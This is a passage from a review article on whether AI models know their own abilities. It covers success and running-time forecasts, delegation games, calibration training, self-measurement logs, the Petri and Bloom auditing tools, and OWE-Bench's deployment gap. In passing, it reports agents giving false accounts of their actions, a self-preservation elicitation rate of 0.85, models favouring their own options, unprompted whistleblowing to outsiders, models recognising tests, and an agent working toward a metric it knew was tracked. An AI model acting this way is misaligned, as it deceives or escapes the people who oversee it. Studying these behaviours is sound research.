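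| Model | Forecast | Overconfidence (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | After | 39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | After | 34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
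| | After, looking for bugs | 40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Gemini's average forecast of success fell from 99% before the work to 77% after it reviewed its patches. Every Brier score in the table is worse than the 0.25 a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were at least 0.7, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3.

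Seeing the finished patch did not help the models discriminate, and all three had a slightly higher AUROC when predicting before the work than after an ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but one case suggests how seeing a patch could make a forecast worse. A task for the web browser qutebrowser required adding a new dark-mode setting. Beforehand, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the model would know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

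Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its forecasts. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about as much on patches that worked (0.11) as on patches that failed (0.12), so the agent had only become more pessimistic. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts would have calibrated them better. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell further on patches that failed (0.16 against 0.08 for Claude, 0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini), which would be a gain in discrimination, but the sample is too small to be sure. The search for bugs also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

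The agents also judged work in progress when it was a quarter, half and three-quarters done. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which was below its true success rate. These drops were little use as a warning, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and for Claude it fell slightly more on the successes. The Sonnet models in the earlier experiment had grown more confident as they worked, but they were judging their own unfinished work, while here a second agent was reading the first agent's work on harder problems.

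### When performance catches up with the forecast

Low overconfidence is not always a sign of good judgement. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small, nine-billion-parameter models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Each model forecast its success on command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository, using only the task description.

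These are the results on the easier of two benchmarks. The mean forecast is the sum of the other two figures.

| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 80% |

The success rates span 31 points and the forecasts only 9. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident mostly because it solved more tasks. On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell, so overconfidence rose by two or three points. GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark was better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40, but forecasting 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20.

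The same thing may explain why a newer model seems modest. In some studies, the model estimates a score instead of a probability, such as an agent's mark on hidden tests or a model's place on a general capability index. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. After finishing, the agent estimated its score from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this estimate with the percentage of hidden tests its program passed.

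Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to how well each task went. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes estimating in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86 for each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

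But Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average in this study, so it had almost no room to overestimate. A model that usually estimated its score at about 85 would overestimate if its true average were 65 and underestimate if it were 97. Results on the hardest program, a rebuild of the PHP language, support this reading. Opus 5 and Sol both detected that their attempts had gone badly, but they still guessed about 70, when their true scores were 7 and 14.5. This preliminary study does not show how Opus 5 would rate itself across a range of tasks that it often fails.

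*AgentTime* is mainly about another practical forecast, how long a job will take. Three newer agents, running on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, forecast their running times on 222 tasks and then did the tasks with no time limit. Most forecasts were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although when asked to work for a given time, it could get within a factor of about 1.2. Checking a clock let it control its running time but didn't help it predict how long a task would take.

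The agents relied on their logs to tell how long a finished task had taken, and estimated poorly without them. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for the duration, Sol's answers were typically within 7% of the truth. After they removed timestamps and other clues from the transcript, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents by a factor of about 2.6.

### Judging confidence from choices

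A stated probability may reflect how an assistant has learned to talk about its abilities. Animals can't state probabilities, so researchers give them a difficult test, let them skip questions, and check whether they skip the ones they would have got wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this approach to language models.

In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of hard questions to establish which ones it can get right. Later it sees how a teammate did on 50 other questions, and then it gets a new series. It can answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. It never states how confident it is. A model that can tell when it knows an answer should keep those questions and delegate the rest.

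Alternatively, the model might delegate whichever questions look difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, its length, how hard people had rated it and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured, on a scale where 1 is perfect, how well the model's choice to answer still tracked whether it had been right earlier.

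Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest figure was 0.3. Many of the others were also above zero, and newer models tended to do better. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman also compared the choices with how evenly the model had originally spread its probability over the possible answers. This link reached almost 0.5, which suggests that some models can use an internal signal related to their uncertainty.

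Visible features often mattered as much as that signal, but nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were misleading. For example, several models tended to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they answered those better than average. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than either member would have been alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

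Poor play can also have causes unrelated to self-knowledge. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, describes Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as delegating too much and GPT-4.1 as delegating too little. A model with a good sense of its own knowledge would still lose points if it were reluctant to delegate. Most OpenAI models were reluctant to delegate, even when the teammate's record was perfect.

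The models' choices were more informative than their statements. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their answers depended more on the visible features than their choices did, and in most cases less on the model's original uncertainty. The explanations that models volunteered were even less informative. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed in one reply to have answered 22% of the earlier questions correctly and in another 64%, though the game had not shown it how many it got right.

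A second game tested whether models know what they would answer, not just whether they would be right. The model saw a question it had answered before, with its answer removed, and was told that the answer had been wrong. To change its answer on purpose, it had to work out what it had said. Ackerman compared how often the model changed its answer in this case with how often it did when told only that its response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at best about half of what it should have been. For some, added randomness or a habit of picking unlikely options could explain the increase. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had results on both question sets that fitted none of the alternative explanations he tested.

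### Training an agent on its own outcomes

If models forecast badly because their training didn't reward good forecasts, developers could add such a reward. Earlier methods mostly trained a model's confidence in a single answer or step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent's confidence on whether the whole task eventually succeeded. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and had to complete household chores in a text-based game called ALFWorld.

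With every action, the agent wrote the probability that it would finish the task. It tried each task six times, and each forecast was scored against the outcome of its attempt. The agent earned a reward for success, plus a separate reward of $1 - (c - y)^2$ for each forecast, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is the outcome. In a failed attempt, a forecast of 0.8 earned 0.36 and a forecast of 0.2 earned 0.96. The forecast reward is one minus the Brier score, so its expected value was highest when the agent stated its true chance of success.

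Calibration improved sharply in all four versions of the training. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success, measured within groups of similar forecasts, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. It completed only about a fifth of the tasks, so it could have closed most of the gap by lowering every forecast.

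Its discrimination also improved. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. Training only on the format of the forecasts produced no clear gain, and the agent's success rate stayed about the same throughout.

However, an AUROC calculated over all steps can be misleading. A forecast may be higher because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or only because the attempt is near its end. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so even a formula that uses only the step number can predict failure. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent's forecasts in two of three environments.

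Hathidara therefore looked only at early steps and separated two abilities: knowing which tasks the agent will fail, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Before training, the AUROC was 0.83 for the first and 0.61 for the second. Training raised the first to between 0.85 and 0.90, although the gain was statistically clear in only one of the four versions. Training did not detectably change the second.

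The agent mainly learned to recognise unpromising tasks sooner. Before training, its most likely forecast at the first step was exactly 0.50 on all 64 tasks. After training, it could partly rank the tasks at that step, before it had seen the result of any action. In a second game, TextWorld, it also got better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but only in the early steps.

### Knowledge of itself or knowledge of the task

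As with other self-predictions, a good forecast of success shows self-knowledge only if it reflects how the model differs from others, because anyone can guess that a one-line repair is more likely to succeed than a change across forty files.

The contract game could not test for this. To give every model the same odds, Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with a few replacements for two models released later. A model that knew only which tasks are hard for language models could have made every decision correctly. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to do worse on the same subjects, so ordinary exams have nearly the same limitation.

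Models that perform differently may still make similar forecasts. On one of the command-line tasks in *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Forecasts of running time on ProgramBench show a similar pattern. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to forecast about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and looked badly wrong. A forecast like this may describe how long such tasks usually take and match one model's time by luck.

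Comparing attempts at the same task, as Hathidara did, fully controls for the task's difficulty. But this is a stricter test than self-knowledge requires. An agent might know that it is unusually bad at finding objects in the game without being able to tell which of its six attempts will fail. Hathidara did not compare the agent with other models, so the gains he found between tasks could come from that kind of self-knowledge or from a better sense of which tasks are hard for any agent.

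The Delegate Game comes closer, since some link between choices and uncertainty remained after Ackerman removed the effect of visible difficulty. But he did not account for how other models had done on the same questions. If a question is hard for all models in a way that its topic and length do not reveal, a model could delegate it without using any information specific to itself. A more direct test would use questions that one model can answer and another of similar ability cannot, and check whether each model keeps the ones it can answer.

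A good forecast helps someone decide what to delegate, whatever the forecast is based on. But if it reflects only the difficulty of the task, another model could make it, and a stronger one might do better. Suvarna and colleagues found that a stronger model did do better at judging finished work. They gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. A random pick would have been correct 42% of the time. Qwen picked a correct attempt 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time.

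## Measurement tools a system builds for itself

An agent that forecasts its success badly can still count how often it succeeds. Self-measurement turns a question about oneself into a procedure with five steps. Suppose a coding agent needs to know whether it declares bugs fixed without checking:

1. It chooses a property, which here is how often it reports a fix as working without having run the project's tests.
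2. It decides what would count as evidence, such as a message that the bug is fixed with no test run after the last change to the code.
3. It builds a log or a test. Here the harness records the time of every change, test run and message.
4. It runs the log or test. After 200 tasks, a script finds 30 such messages.
5. It changes its view of itself, from "I always check my fixes" to "I skipped the check in 15% of tasks".

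The agent also has to save the figure in a file that the harness loads in the next conversation. Otherwise the model will again say that it always checks.

Choosing the evidence is often the hard part of testing a model's claims about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) scores models' statements against "behavioral ground truth" taken from the model's own outputs. For example, to find out whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's answer, the researchers run both versions and compare the answers. An agent that can call its own model could do the same instead of predicting the result. A claim such as "I am careful" can't be tested this way until someone decides which outputs would count as careless.

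### Logs, tests, copies and memories

| Method | Example | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of behaviour | Counting fixes reported without a test run | What the agent tends to do in the work it gets | Situations it has not met |
| Test of its own work | Running a program on cases with known results | Whether this piece of work succeeded | Whether the next one will |
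| Experiment on fresh copies | Putting one question to 50 copies of the model | How the model behaves in a staged situation, and what changes its behaviour | How the agent behaves with its own notes and history |
| Memory of past outcomes | A file of earlier tasks, forecasts and results | Which kinds of task go well, and how far off the forecasts are | Tasks unlike the earlier ones |

A log takes little effort to keep, but the harness should write it, because agents have given false accounts of their own actions. A test of a single program measures that program, so an agent can learn about its own abilities only by combining the results of many such tests.

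Experiments on copies are the best way to find causes. Suppose that 8 of 50 copies abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and 20 of 50 do so when the same user also claims to be a professor. Nothing else differs, so the claim probably caused more copies to give in. This would be harder to establish from a log of real conversations, because professors may also ask harder questions.

A memory of past outcomes helps only if the agent uses it well, and only some models did in the contract game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, and the first results suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

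A model cannot learn its name from any of these methods, because the name is a fact about the developer's records. It also cannot use them to learn what is happening inside its network unless it can read its own activations, which an ordinary agent cannot do.

### An agent's log of its own activities

*Building a Mirror That Doesn't Lie* is a blog post whose stated author is a language-model agent that was two and a half weeks old when it began the project. The post is one agent's account of itself, so it can illustrate self-measurement but is poor evidence of how well the method works.

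The agent argues that the same process produces "I'm curious" and "the sky is blue", and that no inner observer reads off the agent's true state. This claim is stronger than the concept injection experiments support, since some models do detect some changes to their activations. But it is a good reason not to take "I'm curious" at face value, and the agent decided to examine its past actions instead.

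For each session, the system logged the time, a short description and one of six activity types: build, analysis, writing, social, explore or help. It had thought its interests were broad, but after the first week "explore" made up 43% of the entries, and most of that exploring was philosophical self-reflection.

The agent also calculated the entropy of its activities, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread:

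$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of activity type $i$. Six equal shares would give 2.58 bits. If "explore" took 43% and the other five types split the rest equally, the entropy would still be 2.31 bits, or 89% of the maximum, so an agent that looked only at this number might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The exploring kept returning to one subject, but someone had to read the descriptions to find that out, because neither the entropy nor the 43% share measures subject matter.

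The agent later added a field for what had triggered each activity. The options were curiosity, an outside event, earlier work that needed continuing, a request from someone called Tutu, and a rule that forced a change after three activities of the same type. If the rule triggered too many of the activities, the variety in the log would be mechanical. The rule is also weak, since an agent could obey it and still spend 75% of its sessions exploring. A request from Tutu is easier to check than curiosity, because the request leaves a trace, while "curiosity" is the agent's own account of its motive.

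Then the agent read about personality psychology and began tagging every entry for its function, the kind of engagement, its novelty and who benefited. The system could now calculate a ratio of 0.3 and classify it as "too divergent". But the ratio was another self-description, because the agent had assigned all the tags behind it. The agent eventually deleted the scheme and kept only the time, the description and the trigger, so the log no longer had the field that had produced the 43%.

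The post concludes that the agent should have started from records it could not write to suit itself, such as the history of changes to its files, logs of calls to other services and data from outside platforms. An agent can falsely claim that it wrote a script out of curiosity, but its claims do not affect whether the script exists or who has used it since.

Even then, the agent would still know which metrics it had set for itself, and it had begun working towards a ratio once it knew the ratio was being tracked. "I can't give myself a test I don't know about", it writes. It could get around this, at least partly, by testing fresh copies of itself, which start without its notes and don't know what it is counting. But a copy also lacks everything else in those notes, so it may behave differently.

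### Asking models to estimate their own capability

A system that can test itself does not necessarily have better self-knowledge. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) reports what he calls "quick experimental results" on the latest Claude and OpenAI models. He asked each one "Which AI model do you think you are?" without a system prompt, and let it spread its probability over several guesses. The models identified their family, such as Claude, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version.

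A model without a system prompt could still learn its name from the metadata that accompanies its answers, but it can't easily tell whether that metadata is real. *The Mirror Test* (2026), an experiment by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, showed three models a fabricated record that named a different model. GPT-6 Sol accepted the false identity in all three of its sessions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it in all of theirs. Three sessions per model are far too few to estimate how often each would accept a false identity.

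Variengien also asked the models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, giving more credit for harder ones. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is at the top of Anthropic's range and Haiku is at the bottom.

He then gave models free access to the web and code so they could test their own capabilities. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came from models that worked out their knowledge cutoff and inferred that they were released after it.

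That inference is reasonable but limited. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model that assumes it is the previous year's leader will guess about 14 points too low, and learning the date should correct some of that error. But the date doesn't distinguish between models from the same period, so Fable and Haiku would reach the same answer this way if their cutoffs are similar.

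A direct measurement was possible in principle. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score of a model with a given index. The curves are logistic, so in simplified form

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(E-b)}} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad E = b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the share of correct answers, $E$ is the index, $b$ is the index at which a model gets half the questions right, and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. Take an invented benchmark with $b = 150$ and $a = 0.1$. An agent puts 50 of its questions to fresh copies of its model, and they answer 40 correctly. The estimate is 164, with a 95% range of roughly 158 to 173. That is about as wide as a year of progress, but several hundred questions from a few benchmarks would narrow it considerably. The agent would have to avoid questions that its training data had already answered.

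Variengien suspects that models have no memory of the millions of hard tasks they solved in training, and that their picture of themselves comes mostly from pretraining text about older models. This would explain why their estimates start too low, but not why the estimates remain too low once a model can run tests.

One reason may be that a test score means little by itself. An agent that writes ten hard problems and solves nine has mainly learned that it can solve most of the problems it can write. To turn that score into an index, it would need to know how other models do on the same problems. Looking up a date is also much less work than setting up a proper test.

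Models may also struggle with the last step, revising their view of themselves. The models in the contract game adjusted their confidence too little after failing, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models made only modest use of their own measured rates. Giving a model a finished table of its benchmark scores alongside those of other models could separate the two explanations. If its estimate then became accurate, the difficult step would have been building the test.

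### A model that tests changes to itself

In a more structured experiment, one model did use its test results well. Fan, He and colleagues asked four sizes of Qwen3.5 to improve themselves without any training (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, 2026). Each model received its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could then write code to change the weights of a copy of itself, and could run the copy up to 20 times. Many of the original model's failures came from running out of space. In one case, the 27-billion-parameter model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered.

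The main instrument was a paired test. The edited and unedited copies answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the test reports the average difference between them along with its standard error:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\hat\delta)^2}{m(m-1)}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of problems and $d_i$ is the change in the share of correct answers to problem $i$. Suppose each copy answers ten problems once. The edit turns three wrong answers right and one right answer wrong, and leaves the other six unchanged. The average gain is 0.2, but the standard error is also 0.2, so the edit may have done nothing. With the same proportions on 250 problems, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the gain would be convincing.

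These were the first sessions at each size, plus a second one for the largest model:

| Model | Paired tests | What it did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | Made no edit | Unchanged |
| 4B | 17 | Kept adding edits that failed, then withdrew them all | Unchanged |
| 9B | 18 | Submitted an edit despite its tests | Fell from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 5 | Withdrew an edit that failed | Unchanged |
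| 27B, second session | 15 | Kept an edit that its tests favoured | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% |

The 9B model ran more tests than the 27B model and still wrecked its copy. Each row is a single session, and any edit on disk when a session ended counted as submitted, so the 9B model may only have failed to delete its edit in time. But in a second task, where the models had to repair a copy that the researchers had damaged, the 4B and 9B models both submitted repairs that had scored 0% in their own tests.

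In a later version of the experiment, an outside program checked each edit once on reserved problems before the 27B model decided whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times. Two of its submitted edits produced clear gains of 4.1 and 6.6 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues chose the property, supplied the graded answers and built the paired test in advance, while Variengien's models had to devise their own. The 27B model also didn't need to know how it compared with other models, because its unedited copy provided the comparison. As a result, it learned only whether a particular edit helped with a particular kind of problem.

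### Petri and Bloom

Measuring sycophancy or deception requires inventing situations that might bring it out and then judging the replies, because there is no answer key. Two tools from Anthropic use language models for both steps.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. To use it, a researcher writes a short *seed instruction* describing what to investigate. An *auditor* model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the *target* model calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. Afterwards a *judge* model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception, so that researchers can find and read the most worrying conversations.

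The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Some of its findings would have been hard to get by asking the models. When models working for fictional companies found wrongdoing in the files, they sometimes tried to report it to outsiders. A few did so even when the supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean.

Petri looks for behaviours, and Bloom, released two months later, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages. One agent studies a description of the behaviour and then invents scenarios that might elicit it. Another acts out the scenarios with the target. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the *elicitation rate* is the share that score at least 7.

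Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom against differences they had created. They used system prompts to give models ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and compared these models with ordinary ones. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as much. The check shows that Bloom can detect large differences, but not that the rates it measures match those in real use.

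Results depend heavily on which model does the testing. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, compared with 0.23 for the weakest of the 11 judges, though the researchers had partly refined the judging prompts on Claude models' mistakes. One quirk made a model increasingly peppy over a conversation. The quirky model scored about six points above the ordinary one when Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only one point above it when GPT-5 ran them. A low rate can therefore mean that the tester was bad at bringing out the behaviour.

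Bloom is less suitable for measuring ability, since the judge may be unable to determine whether a difficult proof is right or a program works. An agent can check a program better by running it.

The invented situations also have to be believable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks the auditor's moves and sends anything implausible back for a rewrite before the target sees it. The classifier and more realistic seed instructions together reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised that they were in a test, with a median drop of 47%. However, some targets now overlooked the opportunity to misbehave among the ordinary detail.

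### When the tester is also the subject

An agent that can call its own model could run something like Bloom on itself, with copies of the model serving as scenario writer, user, subject and judge. In a published comparison of 16 models, Anthropic used Opus 4.1 at every stage. Opus 4.1 was also one of the 16, so it filled all four roles in its own evaluation.

When the model evaluated itself, its elicitation rate for self-preservation, which covers resisting shutdown or replacement, was 0.85, close to the highest in the comparison. So a model's evaluation of itself can be unflattering. The rate could be too high if a model is unusually good at inventing situations that elicit this behavior from its own copies, and only a second evaluator could determine whether it is.

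When a model both writes and grades its own test, blind spots shared by the two roles are a bigger worry than inflated grades. A model that classifies lavish praise of a user's business plan as ordinary politeness won't write scenarios that test for such praise, or mark it as sycophancy when it happens anyway. Running the test a thousand times would give a precise but wrong answer, because every run would repeat the mistake.

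A model may also favour its own work. One of the four behaviours in the comparison was choosing an option because it was supposedly the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 43% of conversations, and most GPT models did so in more than half. When Gupta and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer, it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. Leaving out the author's name should also help, because models are poor at recognising their own writing.

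Having a different model write the scenarios doesn't guarantee a good test. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, GPT-5.5's proxy scenarios mostly predicted other models' behaviour badly. Using different judges at least makes some errors visible. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic used auditors from two companies on 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts per target, and had judges from three companies score them all. Opus 4.5 was both a judge and a target, so it supplied a third of its own scores. If it had scored itself 0.1 too low on the scale from 0 to 1, its average would have dropped by only about 0.03, and the discrepancy would have been visible by comparison with the other two judges' scores. An agent that tests itself can get much of this protection by sending its transcripts to another company's model.

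## When a self-built test can be trusted

Outside judges can correct mistakes in the marking, but a test can mislead in other ways too. Take the agent that tested fresh copies of its model on 40 questions and found that they abandoned 15% of their correct answers when it objected. The agent can apply that figure to its conversations with real users only if the test meets these conditions:

| Condition | How this test could fail it |
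|---|---|
| It measures the intended property | It counts polite phrases such as "good point" as changed answers |
| Its cases resemble real use | The simulated users object once, but real users keep insisting |
| The grader does not share the subject's errors | The same model wrote the answer key, so a copy that accepts a valid correction may count as giving way |
| There are enough cases | Six changed answers out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 29% |
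| Testing does not change the behaviour | The copies recognise a quiz and stand firm |

### Measuring the intended property

A badly designed test can still produce results that look sound. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much a model can write, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

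An agent that tests copies of itself could make the same mistake and conclude that it lacks an ability it has. Raising the budget and repeating the test would reveal the problem. The agent can also try its test on copies whose behaviour it already knows, as Gupta and colleagues did when they checked Bloom on models with planted quirks. If it tells one copy to always give way and another to never do so, a sound test of sycophancy should return rates near 100% and 0%.

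### Provided cases and hidden cases

An agent usually tests its work on whatever examples it has. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the results carry over to cases the agent has not seen. The benchmark, published by the company Mercor, has 26 expert-written engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, speeding up a database and rebuilding machine parts from drawings. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours.

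For each task, the agent receives a starting solution and some *provided cases*, which it can use for testing. For the drawing task, these are drawings of example parts along with the correct shapes. When the agent has finished, a separate program scores its work on *hidden cases* that it could not inspect or query. The score is

$$100 \times \frac{r-b}{c-b}$$

where $r$ is the raw result, $b$ is the result for the starting solution, and $c$ is the researchers' estimate of the best attainable result. Anything below 0 or above 100 counts as 0 or 100. The starting aircraft has a raw result of 0.227 and the ceiling is 1, so a design with a result of 0.61 scores about 50. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6 across all the tasks.

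The researchers also scored the finished work on the provided cases, using the same formula. The *deployment gap* is this score minus the score on the hidden cases. It averaged 18 points over the 21 tasks where they could measure it, and was at least 10 points for every model.

### A useful ranking and an inflated score

Even an inflated score can help an agent choose between attempts. For each model and task, Cole and colleagues picked the attempt that scored highest on the provided cases. These picks averaged 32.2 on the hidden cases, compared with 25.8 for a random attempt and 38.0 for the attempt that scored highest on the hidden cases themselves. Choosing by the provided cases therefore gained 6.4 of a possible 12.2 points, or 52%.

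| Task | Average hidden score | Deployment gap | Share of the possible gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to solve chess puzzles | 25.5 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Designing concrete buildings | 24.8 | 3.1 | 74% |
| Rebuilding parts from drawings | 21.5 | 19.3 | 68% |
| Compressing a record of database changes | 19.4 | 54.3 | 7% |
| Detecting bearing faults on new machines | 33.1 | 66.9 | 0% |
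| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 17.6 | 52% |

On the drawing task, scores on the provided cases were far too high but still ranked the attempts in roughly the right order. On the bearing task, every attempt had a perfect score on the provided cases, so the scores could not help an agent choose between them. Across the 21 tasks, choosing between attempts generally helped less where the gap was larger (rank correlation −0.81).

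The bearing task and one other widened the gap by design, because their hidden cases came from machines or regions that the provided cases did not cover. Without those two tasks, the average gap falls to 12 points. But a large gap also appeared on some tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, including the database task. On the software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. The researchers selected tasks that leading agents found hard, so the gap may differ for everyday work.

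The gap can also distort comparisons between models. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 35 points, about twice the typical size. In its best attempt at the drawing task, it rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored only 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. If the benchmark had used only the provided cases, Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth.

### What the agents expected

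An agent could allow for the deployment gap if it could predict the gap's likely size. To test whether models can do this, Cole and colleagues gave each one the log of its own finished run and asked it to forecast both scores. They told it that the hidden cases might differ from the provided ones and asked it for the main risk. As on ordinary coding tasks, the forecasts were too high. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average.

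The models expected a gap of only 5.5 points. Underestimating the gap accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points, and the rest came from overestimating their scores on the provided cases. On 14 tasks, the models predicted their provided-case scores to within 5 points on average but expected a gap of 7 points when the true gap was 20.

The models also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the hidden score. The score fell inside the range in 55% of runs, below it in 44%, and almost never above it. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast still obtained 41% of the possible gain, compared with 50% for picking by score on the provided cases from the same set of attempts.

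The agents made these forecasts after the run and might have judged their work differently while doing it. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 read every log, without seeing the hidden scores, and record what each agent had expected and which checks it had built. Opus was one of the fourteen models, but a second model agreed with it on 82% to 91% of the items in a sample.

In 89% of the runs, the agent estimated its own score, and these estimates were 25 points too high on average. Where agents had measured their score on the provided cases, they overestimated their hidden score by 18.5 points, and the gap between the measured and hidden scores on those tasks was 20.4 points. They seem to have assumed that their hidden score would be close to the measured one. In half of the runs, the agent warned that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as inflated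 as in the others.

### Checks that repeat the same cases

The agents failed even though they checked their work. On two of the part-rebuilding tasks, 92% of the programs written by six of the models compared each rebuilt part with the drawing or scan and used the result to choose or repair it. When the researchers disabled this comparison in GPT-6.1 Sol's programs, the raw score fell by 0.26 on the hidden cases and 0.47 on the provided ones. The check made the parts better, but it improved the score nearly twice as much on the provided cases as on the hidden ones.

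Telling agents to check more did not help either. Cole and colleagues had agents spend one more hour on finished solutions to two tasks. Some agents received a neutral instruction, and others were told to compare every change with the original on the provided cases and keep the original unless a change did better. The second group resubmitted the original more often (18% of runs against 3%), but its average score was practically the same. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose, so the agent had no warning.

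The researchers also examined one model's attempts at each of the seven tasks where the provided cases were least useful for choosing, to see what went wrong. In five of them, the main failure was that the model didn't test its solution on cases like the hidden ones. On the database task, Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early and had stress-tested only patterns that its solution already handled. On the bearing task, Sol tuned its solution to a simulator it had built, which was far easier than the real machines.

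### Errors that the author and the test share

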